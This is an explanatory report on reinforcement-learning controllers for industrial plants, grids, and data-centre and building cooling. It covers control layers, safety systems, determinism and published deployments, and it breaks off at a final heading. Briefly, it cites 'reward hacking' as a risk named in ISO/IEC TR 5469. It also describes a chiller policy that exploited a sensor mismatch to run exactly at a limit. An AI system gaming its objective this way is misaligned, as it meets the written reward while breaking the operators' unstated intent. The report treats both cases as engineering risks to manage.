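# Reinforcement learning in power grids and industrial control, and how standards and regulators treat it

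## How plants and grids are controlled, and where a learned policy fits in

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and reward. A program acts on a system, or on a model of one, and receives a score for each outcome. A training algorithm then adjusts the program to maximise the total score over time. The trained program is called a learned policy. It is a function, usually a neural network, that maps measurements to control actions, and no engineer writes it by hand. Companies let learned policies set temperatures, flows and valve positions in some data centres, buildings and process plants, and researchers are testing them for power grids. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) found that most studies in their field still stop at simulation. It therefore matters, for every result,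 whether the policy ran on a model, advised a person or acted on real equipment.

Functional safety standards, cybersecurity standards, grid connection codes and law all affect what may control a boiler or a substation. They developed around controllers whose behaviour an engineer specifies in advance, and nobody specifies a learned policy's behaviour this way. Where this causes problems depends on which part of the plant the policy acts on.

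### One cooling loop

In an office building's air-handling unit, a fan blows air across a coil of pipes carrying chilled water. A valve sets how much water flows through the coil, and a sensor downstream measures the air temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the target value, and moves the valve. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit that holds its supply air at 55 °F (about 13 °C) all year by adjusting a cooling valve and a heating valve.

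The simplest controller only switches, with full cooling above one temperature and none below another. The gap between the two temperatures reduces wear on the equipment but lets the room temperature swing by 1.1 °C or more. A proportional controller instead opens the valve in proportion to the error, the difference between measurement and setpoint. This is smoother but never quite reaches the setpoint, because some error has to remain to keep the valve partly open. The remaining error is the size of the disturbance divided by $1 + K K_p$, where $K$ is how far the temperature moves per unit of valve opening and $K_p$ is the controller's gain. In a simulated heated room with $K K_p = 8$, a 3 °C drop in outdoor temperature left the room permanently 0.33 °C off target.

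A PID controller removes the leftover by also counting how long the error has lasted and how fast it is changing:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_d\,\dot{e}(t)$$

Here $u$ is the valve command, $e$ is the error and $\dot{e}$ is its rate of change. For cooling, the error is measurement minus setpoint, so the valve opens when the air is too warm. The engineer tunes $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$. In buildings, $K_d$ is usually zero because air and water respond too slowly for the rate of change to help much.

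The integral term adds up past errors, so if the loop keeps running overnight while the plant is off, the sum grows for hours. In a simulation of this case by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, the heating valve was fully open after the morning restart and the room overshot its target temperature by more than 6 °C. A standard correction kept the overshoot below half a degree.

### Up from the valve

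Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Engineers commonly sort it into numbered levels using the Purdue model. The version below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with eight partner agencies. The right-hand column adds the cooling example.

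| Level | Typical equipment | In the cooling example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Air-temperature sensor, chilled-water valve |
| 1 | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), remote terminal units | The PLC that runs the PID calculation |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one process | The screen where an operator watches the temperature and changes the setpoint |
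| 3 | Site-wide supervision, data archives | Software that plans how many chillers run and how cold the water should be |

Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. Supervisory control chooses setpoints and on/off states for the controllers below it, without driving valves and motors directly. Loops can also nest, with one loop's output serving as the setpoint of the next. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, gives loop cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

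Grids have similar layers, spread over a much larger area. A control centre polls remote equipment at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new setpoints as required. A power station has its own control system, which must exchange data with the grid's system so that output follows demand. Some devices, such as protective relays, act without instructions from the centre. A relay uses on-board logic to detect a fault and trip a circuit breaker.

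Most of the AI uses CISA lists for levels 0 to 3 are monitoring and advice, such as flagging anomalies and predicting when a machine will need maintenance. At level 1, CISA also notes that some modern controllers run small pre-trained models for jobs such as load balancing. Its examples don't include a policy that writes setpoints for a whole plant.

### The control system and the safety system

Everything described so far, apart from the relay, is part of the basic process control system (BPCS), which runs the plant but does not serve as its safety system. Chemical works, refineries and other plants where an accident could kill people also have a safety instrumented system (SIS), with sensors, logic and valves that bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. Each action the SIS can take, such as closing a fuel valve at high pressure, is called a safety function,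 and engineers grade it from 1 to 4 by how dependable it must be.

The safety instrumented system (SIS) is usually independent of the basic process control system (BPCS), so that a BPCS failure does not disable it. According to NIST, the two were not connected in older designs. In some newer designs they exchange data or come as a single product, but IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industries, still applies.

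A policy that picks chilled-water temperatures sits in the basic process control system (BPCS), as do most learned controllers installed so far. If an engineer relies on the policy to prevent an accident, it becomes part of a safety function and must meet much stricter requirements.

### What reinforcement learning optimises

A heating network at the Technical University of Darmstadt illustrates the parts of an RL problem on real equipment. Two combined heat and power units and a gas boiler supply the network with heat, and a controllable tank stores it. Lademann and colleagues analyse a learned policy that ran on this network.

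The policy receives a *state*, which consists of temperatures at three heights in each storage tank, heat demand, which units are running and for how long, and energy prices. The state is incomplete because three sensors cannot show exactly how much heat a layered tank holds. Every 180 seconds, the policy chooses an *action*, which selects one of three options for each of the four controllable components. The units and boiler can be off or at one of two setpoints, and the store can discharge, idle or charge, which makes 81 possible combinations. The *reward* is the negative of a total cost, which includes electricity, gas, maintenance, and penalties for missed temperatures, frequent starts and short runs.

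Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards:

$$r_{t+1} + \gamma\,r_{t+2} + \gamma^2\,r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and always below 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. At one decision every 180 seconds, a day has 480 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a saving made a day from now counts for less than 1% of the same saving made now, so the policy gains almost nothing by storing heat for tomorrow's expensive hours. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it counts for 62%. The Darmstadt researchers chose $\gamma$ with an automated search.

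The penalty weights have no such obvious test, and a policy optimises the reward as written. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, list "reward hacking" among the risks in TR 5469, their technical report on AI and functional safety. The term covers solutions that score well but break an assumption that nobody put into the reward. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report word for word as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

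### Where the training happens

The Darmstadt policy learned in a simulation model, which engineers calibrated against the real network until its energy totals came within 6% for electricity and 5% for gas over a two-day check. On the real network the policy ran stably but performed significantly worse than in the model. This simulation-to-reality gap is the persistent weakness of training on a model. Such models are also expensive to build, partly because manufacturers often do not disclose how their local controllers work.

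Offline training uses logged data from the plant, so the policy doesn't control any equipment while it trains. But the log mainly records what the old controller did. TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, states, "What is not in the data cannot be learned." For example, if the old controller never let the tank fall below 50 °C, the data don't show what happens at 45 °C.

Learning on the live plant closes both gaps but creates a worse problem, because an RL algorithm finds better actions by trying ones whose results it cannot yet predict. According to the same document, a program that explores at random while connected to a dangerous process is at least as risky as a robot doing so. The usual compromise is to train the policy elsewhere and install a frozen policy, one whose parameters no longer change in service.

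A PID controller reacts to a single error using three tuned gains. It doesn't use forecasts or take cost into account, and engineers have decades of practice in tuning it. Model predictive control (MPC) is a closer alternative to RL. At every step, it uses an explicit model of the plant to compute the best plan over a limited horizon, carries out the first move, and starts again with fresh measurements. RL does the computationally heavy search during training, so in service the computer only has to evaluate the network. However, a learned policy is harder to edit. In MPC, an engineer can change a temperature limit by editing a line in the problem statement, while in a learned policy the limit's effect is spread over the network's parameters. When the plant gains a component or the electricity tariff changes, engineers may need to rework the simulation model and retrain the policy.

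### Three ways to connect a policy

A learned policy is most loosely connected to the plant when it only gives advice. It reads plant data and shows a recommendation on a screen, and an operator decides what to do. CISA suggests routing such recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process. This gives a person the chance to catch a bad recommendation, but the agencies warn that people who see good advice for months may stop checking it.

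In the second arrangement, the policy writes setpoints. The Darmstadt policy does this through an interface on the PLC, where it overrides the rule-based supervisory control. The local loops continue to sequence pumps and valves and to hold temperatures. If the buffer tank's temperature leaves its permitted range (45 to 85 °C in production mode), the PLC restores the rule-based control until the temperature is back in range. This simple fallback controller works because the policy never controls the valves directly.

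A policy can also replace the PID loop and drive actuators directly. It then has to meet the loop's timing requirements, and any abnormal output reaches the valve without passing through a conventional controller. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues add an intermediate case, in which the policy tunes the PID gains while the loop still moves the valve. They also include hybrids of RL and MPC. They object to the habit of treating RL as the successor to PID, since each of these roles requires different authority over the equipment and different preparation.

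CISA's guidance separates passive systems from active ones and recommends limiting active control without a human in the loop, because a fault can escalate before operators notice it. Writing setpoints and driving actuators both count as active. This seems too coarse for a slow thermal plant with intact local control loops, where a bad setpoint inside a clamped range raises costs and reduces comfort over many minutes, while a bad valve command may leave no time to respond.

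### What "non-deterministic" means

People who doubt that learned controllers can be certified often call them non-deterministic. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), a technical report on testing AI, defines a system as deterministic if the same inputs and starting state always produce the same outputs and final state. The starting state matters because a deterministic PID loop that has accumulated error all night gives a different command from a freshly reset one at the same temperature.

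So, normally, is a frozen network. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works this out for a network that detects airport signs. Because the same input always gives the same output, the network's errors are systematic: an input that it gets wrong once, it gets wrong every time. A probability of failure still makes sense, but the chance lies in which inputs turn up:

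$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr\nolimits_X(x)$$

where $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 for every input $x$ that the model $f$ gets wrong and 0 otherwise. A controller is harder to treat this way than a sign detector. Its actions influence which measurements come next, so one bad action can push the plant towards states where the policy is worse still.

Four separate problems hide behind the word.

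**Randomised actions.** Many RL algorithms train a policy that outputs probabilities for actions and explores by drawing an action at random from them. Once the policy is in use, an engineer can remove this randomness by having the computer always take the most probable action.

If a policy keeps learning on site, its parameters change, and the same measurements can produce a different action a month later. The system may still be deterministic if its parameters are counted as part of its starting state, but the controller in service is no longer the one engineers tested. Freezing the parameters prevents this.

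**Numerical differences between machines.** Because computers round, $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$ in the last digits. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on language models, traces varying results to the order of additions, the type of graphics processor and the software version, and cites work showing that much of the variation disappears on fixed hardware with suitable code. Results are easier to reproduce for a small control network on one industrial computer. The differences seldom matter for a continuous setpoint, but they can change a policy's choice between "boiler on" and "boiler off" when the two options score almost equally. Training is less repeatable than operation. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) describes how PyTorch, a common training library, makes execution choices to gain speed, so two runs of the same training code can produce different policies.

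A learned policy can behave unpredictably in states it did not encounter in training. Its neural network returns one definite output for every input, but nobody knows what that output is until someone runs the network on that input. A good output for one input does not guarantee good outputs for similar inputs, because tiny, carefully chosen changes to an input can alter the output drastically.

Functional safety standards usually use the last of these senses. TR 5469, again in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, states that people often call AI outputs "non-predictable" even when the underlying algorithm is deterministic, because the environment is too complex to describe fully. It also raises a separate concern, that continued learning undermines verification. OT engineers also use "deterministic" to describe timing. When NIST asks for deterministic responses, it means responses that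 arrive within a known delay.

The safety engineer is asking about combinations of temperature, load and equipment faults that no test has covered. A vendor who replies that the network is frozen and always gives the same output for the same input has not addressed this concern, because repeating a test on a frozen policy only reproduces the earlier result.

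## Data-centre cooling

Nearly all the electricity that a data centre's servers use turns into heat, which a separate plant carries outside. Chillers and cooling towers make cold water for air-handling units, which blow cooled air through the server racks. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that cooling accounts for 30 to 40% of a typical data centre's energy use.

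Operators track this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy the whole building uses divided by the energy its computers use. A building with no overhead would score 1. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), the latest survey by the institute, which sets standards for data centres, reports an average PUE of 1.52 and little change over seven years.

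### From advice to control at Google

Google's first system only recommended changes, which operators vetted and made themselves. Engineers used past readings from thousands of sensors to train an ensemble of neural networks (several networks that learn the same task separately) to predict the building's future PUE. Two more ensembles predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the software could check whether a recommendation would take the plant past its limits.

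Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, reported that a test at a live data centre cut cooling energy by 40% and PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1, by 15%. A 15% cut in overhead would lower a building's PUE from 1.20 to 1.17. Data Centre Magazine (2026) enlarges the claim to a 15% improvement in PUE itself across Google's global fleet, which would take the same building to 1.02. The evidence Evans and Gao published is a graph of one typical test day, in which PUE drops when the AI's recommendations are turned on and jumps back when they are turned off. The graph is fairly convincing evidence that the recommendations lower PUE, but one day can't establish by how much over a year of changing weather.

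The operators told the developers that they had learned some better habits from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Google therefore built a successor that controls the plant directly, described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018).

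Every five minutes, software in the cloud reads the cooling system's sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The software picks the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that satisfy a set of safety constraints, and sends it to the data centre. The local control system checks the actions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

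Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The software estimates its confidence in each of billions of candidate actions and discards those with low confidence. It checks the best remaining actions against the operators' constraints, and the on-site check then tests them against a separate list. While running, the system continuously monitors for violations and keeps the cloud and the plant in constant communication. If the AI violates a constraint, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state, with a gradual transfer to avoid sudden changes. Conventional rules serve as the fallback controller, and an operator can switch to them at any time. Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

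Most of these mechanisms would work just as well if the controller were bad. The confidence estimate is the exception, because it comes from the networks. In conditions absent from their training data, the networks may all agree and still be wrong. The plant then depends on the operators' constraints and the local check.

Savings grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao measured them in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling (a ton is roughly 3.5 kW of heat removed), against the plants' own history before AI control. They credit the growth to training data, which rose from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Some of the growth may have been seasonal. The graph starts in September 2017 and runs through the winter, and Dan Fuenffinger, one of Google's operators, said the system had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water. Alternating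 the old and new controllers within the same weeks would have separated the two effects.

If the controller improved with more data, its policy was changing, so tests before launch could not have covered the version running in July 2018, and assurance had to come from the constraints around the controller.

### Whether Google's system counts as reinforcement learning

Neither of Google's posts uses the term reinforcement learning. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) does not count the system as confirmed RL until a public primary source shows that it uses an RL controller "rather than predictive control". The published description fits predictive control, since a model forecasts the effect of each option and an optimiser picks the best one.

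One source comes close to meeting Rawat's condition. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, mostly staff of DeepMind and Google, ran chiller-plant trials with the equipment company Trane. They wrote that their core RL algorithm is "similar to the one used for controlling the cooling in Google's data centers". Their networks take the current state $s_t$ and a candidate action $a_t$, and learn to predict average power over the next $h$ steps:

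$$Q(s_t, a_t) \approx \frac{1}{h}\sum_{k=0}^{h-1} P_{t+k}$$

where $P$ is the power the plant actually drew. The controller discards candidates that break a limit or that the networks predict will break one. From the rest it normally picks the action with the lowest $\mu + \alpha\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the ensemble's average energy prediction, $\sigma$ is the spread between its members and $\alpha$ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an action.

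The source of the numbers makes this RL, although it also looks like prediction plus optimisation. $P$ records what happened after action $a_t$ while the controller in use at the time kept making the later decisions, so $Q$ estimates the action's longer-run value under the existing policy. Picking the best action by that estimate produces a better policy. Luo and colleagues retrained every day on the data the new policy had generated, then improved the policy again. This loop is policy iteration, a standard RL method.

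The disagreement is over what Google's networks forecast in 2018 and how Google retrained them, and Gamble and Gao don't give enough detail to settle either question. Their remark that the system improves with data fits the RL reading. Rawat declines to count the system, but a few paragraphs earlier in the same survey describes the Trane work as building on "earlier reinforcement learning for Google data-center cooling". Google's controller was probably RL in the sense that Luo and colleagues use, though "similar" does not mean "the same". A safety engineer can mostly ignore the label, because on either reading the controller uses a neural network's forecast to choose its actions.

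### Three hours of exploration on a server floor

Google's plant-level work adjusted water temperatures. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, a separate Google team (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) controlled the fans and water valves of dozens of air-handling units, which use cold water to cool hot air, on one large server floor. Each unit already had its own PID control, but the units did not coordinate, so some could do little while others ran at full capacity, and a supervisory program had to rebalance them.

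The team started with a model that predicted no change at all. For three hours, every fan and valve followed a random walk. Each control had to stay within a range that past data suggested was safe, and it could move only a limited amount in each 30-second step. From the resulting readings the team fitted a linear model:

$$x_t = \sum_{k=1}^{5} A_k\,x_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} B_k\,u_{t-k} + C\,d_{t-1}$$

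Here $x$ contains the temperatures and air pressures, $u$ the fan speeds and valve positions, and $d$ the server power and incoming water temperature, which the controller cannot change. The model learns the matrices $A_k$, $B_k$ and $C$. The team kept these matrices manageable by assuming that each sensor depends only on nearby equipment and that identical stretches of the floor behave alike.

Every 30 seconds, the controller used MPC with this learned model to keep temperatures and pressures near their setpoints while using little fan power and water. It set the fans and valves directly, without a PID loop.

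The team also trained a model on a week of logs from the PID controllers, 56 times as much data as the random exploration had produced. With both systems close to their targets, the controller that used exploration data had a lower average cost, 110.2 units against 117.9 for the one that used logs. The PID controllers had kept conditions so steady that the logs contained little information about the effect of moving a valve.

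The team ran the new controller for one day with the same kind of temperature target as PID and compared the results with a week of PID operation. The costs below are in the units of the controller's objective and cover only periods when conditions were near target.

| Incoming water | Server load (share of maximum) | PID | Learned model with MPC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20.5 °C or below | 0.7 or below | 95.3 | 106.4 |
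| Above 20.5 °C | 0.7 or below | 107.9 | 104.9 |
| 20.5 °C or below | Above 0.7 | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 0.7 | 187.8 | 128.7 |
| All conditions | All loads | 142.2 | 116.7 |

PID was cheaper in easy conditions, with cool water and lightly loaded servers. Overall, the new controller achieved an 18% lower value than PID on the objective it was optimising, and a 6% lower monetary cost. The monetary saving reached about 9% when the new controller directly regulated the temperature of the aisle in front of the servers, which the PID controllers did not do. Lazic and colleagues say a precise figure would need longer experiments. The reduction in labour may matter as much, since setting up cooling control for a new floor typically takes weeks.

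The name is disputed here too. Lazic and colleagues describe the controller in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018) as reinforcement learning. In the published reviews, two referees agree and the third calls it simply model-predictive control (MPC). Its limits on fans and valves are as easy to edit as in any other MPC, which is useful to anyone who has to approve such a controller.

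### Training without touching the plant

Meta avoided live exploration by training its policy in a simulator. Most of its data centres cool with outside air, which must reach the servers at 18–30 °C and 13–80% relative humidity. The policy chooses only the supply airflow setpoint, which determines how hard the fans run and, in hot or dry weather, how much water the plant evaporates into the air.

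Training starts from a real observation in the building's logs. The algorithm tries actions in a physics-based simulator of the building, keeps the pairs of state and action that earn the highest reward, and trains the policy network on those. The simulator can also produce conditions that the logs lack, or simulate a new building that has no logs yet.

The policy has set the airflow directly in one pilot region since 2021. Meta reported in 2024 that it had cut supply-fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average. It also reported that temperatures had always stayed within specification and that it was rolling the policy out to its other existing data centres. The 20% applies only to the supply fans, while Google's 30% is an improvement in energy per unit of cooling, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which controller is better.

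Zhan and colleagues had no simulator and no freedom to explore. Their policy learned entirely from the logs of a commercial data centre in China, the kind of data that had served Lazic and colleagues less well. To get more out of the logs, they built some structure into the model. It treats the room as a graph that links neighbouring sensors to each other and to the cooling units that affect them. It also contains one network, $f$, that predicts how the room will change over the next step, and another, $g$, that predicts the change with time running backwards. Training penalises any mismatch between them:

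$$\ell = \lVert f(z_s, z_a) + g(z_s + f(z_s, z_a),\, z_a) \rVert^2$$

where $z_s$ and $z_a$ are the model's internal encodings of the state and the action. A step forward followed by a step back should end where it started. The team calls this time-reversal symmetry and presents it as physics. Heat does not flow backwards in a real room, so it seems better to think of the term as a consistency check that keeps the model from fitting noise. The check did help: the model's predictions got worse when the team removed it.

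The training objective favours actions with a high estimated long-run value. It penalises actions that differ from those in the logs and actions on which $f$ and $g$ disagree.

The policy ran for more than 2,000 hours in two server rooms during 2024, directly controlling fan speeds and valve openings. Staff at the data-centre operator, Global Data Solutions, co-wrote the paper, and the company paid for part of the work. It first let the policy control four of a room's eleven cooling units, then six, then all eleven. The cooling units used 14 to 21% less energy per kilowatt-hour used by the servers than they did under the default PID controllers, and Zhan and colleagues observed no violation of the temperature limits.

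The evidence for the top of that range is weaker than for the bottom. The 20% and 21% results come from autumn runs of about two days and one day, when the policy controlled every unit, while the PID baseline comes from two days in May. In a longer comparison, four units ran under the policy for 14 days and then under PID for 14 days, and the policy also did better at every level of server load.

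The metric is also incomplete because it counts only the electricity that the cooling units use. The policy saves energy mainly by slowing the fans while opening the water valves a little wider. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so a fan at 90% speed uses 27% less power. The metric omits the extra energy the chillers use to supply more cold water, which Zhan and colleagues expect to be marginal. In one of the two rooms, the total saving with every unit under control was equivalent to about 1.2% of the servers' own consumption.

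The team also built a small testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit, where mistakes would not affect customers. Two established RL methods saved energy there but were poor at keeping the cold aisle below its 22 °C limit. The team's own method did not exceed the limit in its six-hour runs. Offline training alone doesn't guarantee that a policy will keep temperatures within a limit.

### What suppliers and operators report

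Google and Meta built their own controllers, but most other data centres would have to buy one. The supplier that appears most often in recent announcements is Phaidra, a Seattle company whose chief executive, Jim Gao, co-wrote both of Google's posts.

Phaidra's most detailed claim concerns liquid cooling for AI chips. When a large computing job starts, thousands of chips can go from idle to full power within seconds. A PID controller responds only after the coolant warms up, a delay of three to five minutes, according to Phaidra (2026). Operators therefore over-cool the whole facility as a buffer. Phaidra's RL agent instead uses the racks' power draw to send new setpoints to the coolant distribution units in under ten seconds. Phaidra reported that in tests on an NVIDIA cluster and at the cloud provider CoreWeave, temperature overshoots were 75 to 80% smaller than with well-tuned PID. Phaidra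 and CoreWeave are now extending the system across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet.

These tests ran on production equipment, which makes them stronger evidence than most published studies. But the PID controller in the comparison reacted only to coolant temperature, while the agent also had the power readings. Conventional controllers can use power readings too, through feedforward control, so some of the improvement may come from the extra measurement rather than the learning. A smaller overshoot saves energy only if the operator trusts the new controller enough to run the coolant warmer.

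Other customers have been less specific. Phaidra's *News & announcements* lists ST Telemedia Global Data Centres, which said in 2024 that it was working to deploy Phaidra's control service in Singapore. It also lists a pilot that the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates announced with the operator Khazna in February 2026. Aligned Data Centers followed in September 2026, but it deployed Prism, which provides "AI-driven insights" to operators and is therefore an advisory tool, easily confused with the control service in a customer list.

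The performance figures come mostly from suppliers. IDEA (2025), a district-energy trade association, repeats a claim that Phaidra's technology cuts cooling energy by 25%. *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers* (Tkacik, 2026) gives the same percentage for what a Penn State agent trained in a virtual data centre "could" save. The matching figures do not support either claim. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, a 2026 review, states that "deployment evidence has not kept pace with algorithmic sophistication." Donnellan and colleagues suggest one reason is that the few organisations with experience keep their results private for fear of giving away a competitive advantage.

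Operators remain wary of AI control. In Uptime's 2026 survey, 31% would let a properly trained AI system set parameters such as cooling setpoints within fixed ranges, down from 35% a year earlier, but 71% would let it analyse sensor data or prioritise alarms. The survey did not specify a type of AI, and Donnellan and colleagues think that stories about consumer chatbots' errors have influenced the answers.

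Smolaks (2025), in *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls*, lists more specific objections, including loss of control, opaque decisions and unclear accountability. Smolaks nevertheless considers the efficiency gains from AI cooling control proven, and expects operators to start, much as Google did, with advisory tools, which save less but build confidence. Another supplier, Vigilent, has used machine learning in cooling control since 2008 and says it has never caused an outage. Vigilent credits fail-safes that switch to full cooling if the AI has a problem.

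### Why data centres came first

A data centre can respond safely to almost any fault in its cooling optimiser by cooling harder, as Vigilent's fail-safe illustrates. This wastes electricity for a while but harms nothing. Many chemical processes have no comparable adjustment that always makes them safer.

The large volumes of water and air in a data centre warm slowly, so there is usually time for a local control system to reject a bad setpoint or for an operator to take over. Google's controller acted every five minutes, and a referee for Lazic and colleagues wondered whether acting every 30 seconds was more often than necessary. Luo and colleagues say that the cooling demand of a Google data centre is relatively stable, whereas demand in a commercial building changes with the number of people inside.

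Google trained its first networks on readings that its sensors were already collecting, and more than 90% of the operators in Uptime's survey are at least mostly confident in the accuracy of their own sensor readings. Google and Meta also own the building, the cooling plant, the servers and the control software, so the people who wanted the savings could change the local controls themselves and accept the risk on the company's behalf. Zhan and colleagues worked in someone else's data centre and had to earn access to a few cooling units at a time.

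Finally, the harm from an overheated server room is mostly financial. Among operators in Uptime's survey who had suffered a significant outage of any kind, 71% put the cost of the worst one at $100,000 or more. That justifies caution, but it is a business risk that a company can weigh against its electricity bill.

The argument from slowness is weaker for the new AI clusters, because their heat output can jump within seconds. However, their chips slow themselves down when they get too hot, independently of the cooling controller. This protects the hardware, but the operator loses computing time.

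## Heating and cooling of buildings

Offices, shops and university campuses use much the same chillers and cooling towers as data centres. Luo and colleagues ran their trials with Trane on two such plants. One cools several buildings on a university campus, and the other serves a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

### What the policy measured and controlled

A chiller plant has two water loops. Chilled water carries heat from the building to the chillers, and condenser water carries it on to cooling towers outdoors. At both sites, a set of hand-written rules called the sequence of operations normally decides which machines run and at what setpoints. During the trials, the learned policy made these decisions every five minutes. It received 50 readings, such as temperatures, flow rates and on/off states, which engineers had selected from the 176 available. Its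 output had twelve parts, with these ranges at one of the sites:

| Action | Range |
| --- | --- |
| Water temperature setpoint for each of three chillers | 4.4 to 11.1 °C |
| Cooling-tower temperature setpoint | 4.4 to 37.8 °C |
| Condenser-water flow | 44 to 341 litres per second |
| Chilled-water pressure difference | 86 to 138 kPa |
| Chilled-water temperature in free cooling (compressors off, in cold weather) | 5.6 to 11.1 °C |
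| Number of chillers running with compressors | 0 to 3 |
| Number of chillers in free cooling | 0 to 3 |
| Number of cooling towers, condenser-water pumps and chilled-water pumps | 1 to 3 of each |

The engineers wrote rules to decide how many chillers ran, instead of leaving that choice to the neural networks, because the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead and a chiller may switch on or off only once every two hours.

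The policy had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. Software can guarantee a limit on an action by never proposing anything outside it. A limit on a reading, such as supply water no warmer than 7.2 °C, depends on how the plant responds, so the controller has to predict it. Ten networks, each trained from a different random starting point, predict the highest or lowest value that each limited reading will reach in the next 15 minutes. For an upper limit $u$, the controller keeps an action $a$ in state $s$ only if

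$$\mu_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(s,a) \le u$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma_c$ is their spread and $\alpha$ was set to 1. For example, if the networks predict a peak of 7.0 °C with a spread of 0.3 °C, the sum is 7.3 °C and the controller rejects the action. It ran this check on up to 100,000 candidate actions at each step.

The controller explored in 5% of its decisions, about 14 a day. It chose at random among the actions that had passed the check, favouring those that looked promising but for which the networks' outputs differed. These were therefore experiments on occupied buildings, within limits that depended partly on predictions.

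The sequence of operations ran the plant by default and served as the fallback controller. The policy took over only when an operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the sequence of operations if the policy broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no action that satisfied every limit. Either DeepMind or Trane, which supplied the building management system, could also switch the policy off by hand, and Trane had to flip the switch again before the policy could resume.

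### Energy savings at the two plants

The policy and the rules controlled each plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after every handover, so that one controller's effects did not count towards the other's results. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within each group. This design gives much better evidence than the before-and-after comparison behind Google's 30% figure.

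The policy used about 9% less energy than the control rules at the university and 13% less at the mixed-use complex. Sensor readings went outside their limits about as often under the policy as under the rules. Trane had tuned the rules before the trials, so the savings might be larger at an average plant. But an ordinary building could also get some of the benefit by having an engineer retune its rules.

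Some of the savings came from colder condenser water. The cooling towers used more power to produce it, but the chillers used less, and the plant's total power use fell. The rules had kept the condenser water temperature setpoint fixed.

The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the machines run close to capacity and there is little to optimise. Both trials took place between the hot and cool seasons. Luo and colleagues think the variety of conditions makes the result more likely to hold all year, but their breakdown suggests a smaller percentage saving in a hot summer, when the plant uses most energy. They also counted only the chiller plant's energy. If the policy supplies warmer water, fans elsewhere in the building may use more energy, which the result would not include.

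Another of the policy's savings depends on a mismatch between two sensors. One chiller's own sensor read 1.1 °C higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the 7.2 °C limit applied. The policy learned to set that chiller to 8.3 °C, which put the supply water exactly at the limit. If a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint will produce water that is too warm until the networks adjust.

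### Learning from a plant that rarely varies

Most of the problems that Luo and colleagues list come from the data. They had no accurate simulator, only logs from less than a year of operation under fixed rules, and many settings in those logs never changed. The first networks predicted the logged energy use well from the weather and load alone. Their predictions barely changed when the engineers changed the actions, so the networks were useless for choosing actions.

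Ordinary prediction error did not reveal the fault, so the team wrote tests based on engineering knowledge. For instance, two chillers should use more power than one at a load of 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. The team took a recorded state, changed one action and checked whether the prediction moved in the right direction by about the right amount. The average result over a few dozen such relationships became the main criterion for deploying a new model. These tests are more informative than an accuracy score for anyone approving a learned controller, although they cover only the relationships that someone thought to test.

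The team improved the networks by giving each group of predictions only its relevant inputs. The networks learned how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use only after the team discarded the old logs and trained them solely on data from the policy's own operation. This data was about a tenth the size of the old logs, but it contained varied actions. Google's server-floor experiment had produced a similar finding. Only about 300 new samples arrived each day, while the building managers expected the policy to perform as well as the rules within a few weeks.

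The limits were also difficult to write down. Managers could recognize when something was wrong with a plant, but they had never had to express every unacceptable condition as a formula. Some limits contradicted each other and left the policy with no permissible action. Others forbade actions that were routine under the old rules, and the engineers relaxed these limits during the trials.

The plants also changed over time, because chillers lose efficiency over months as dirt and scale build up, then recover at once when they are cleaned. Luo and colleagues could not measure how much each of their fixes contributed, because that would have required running two versions of the policy for long periods under comparable conditions.

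### RL against MPC in an occupied house

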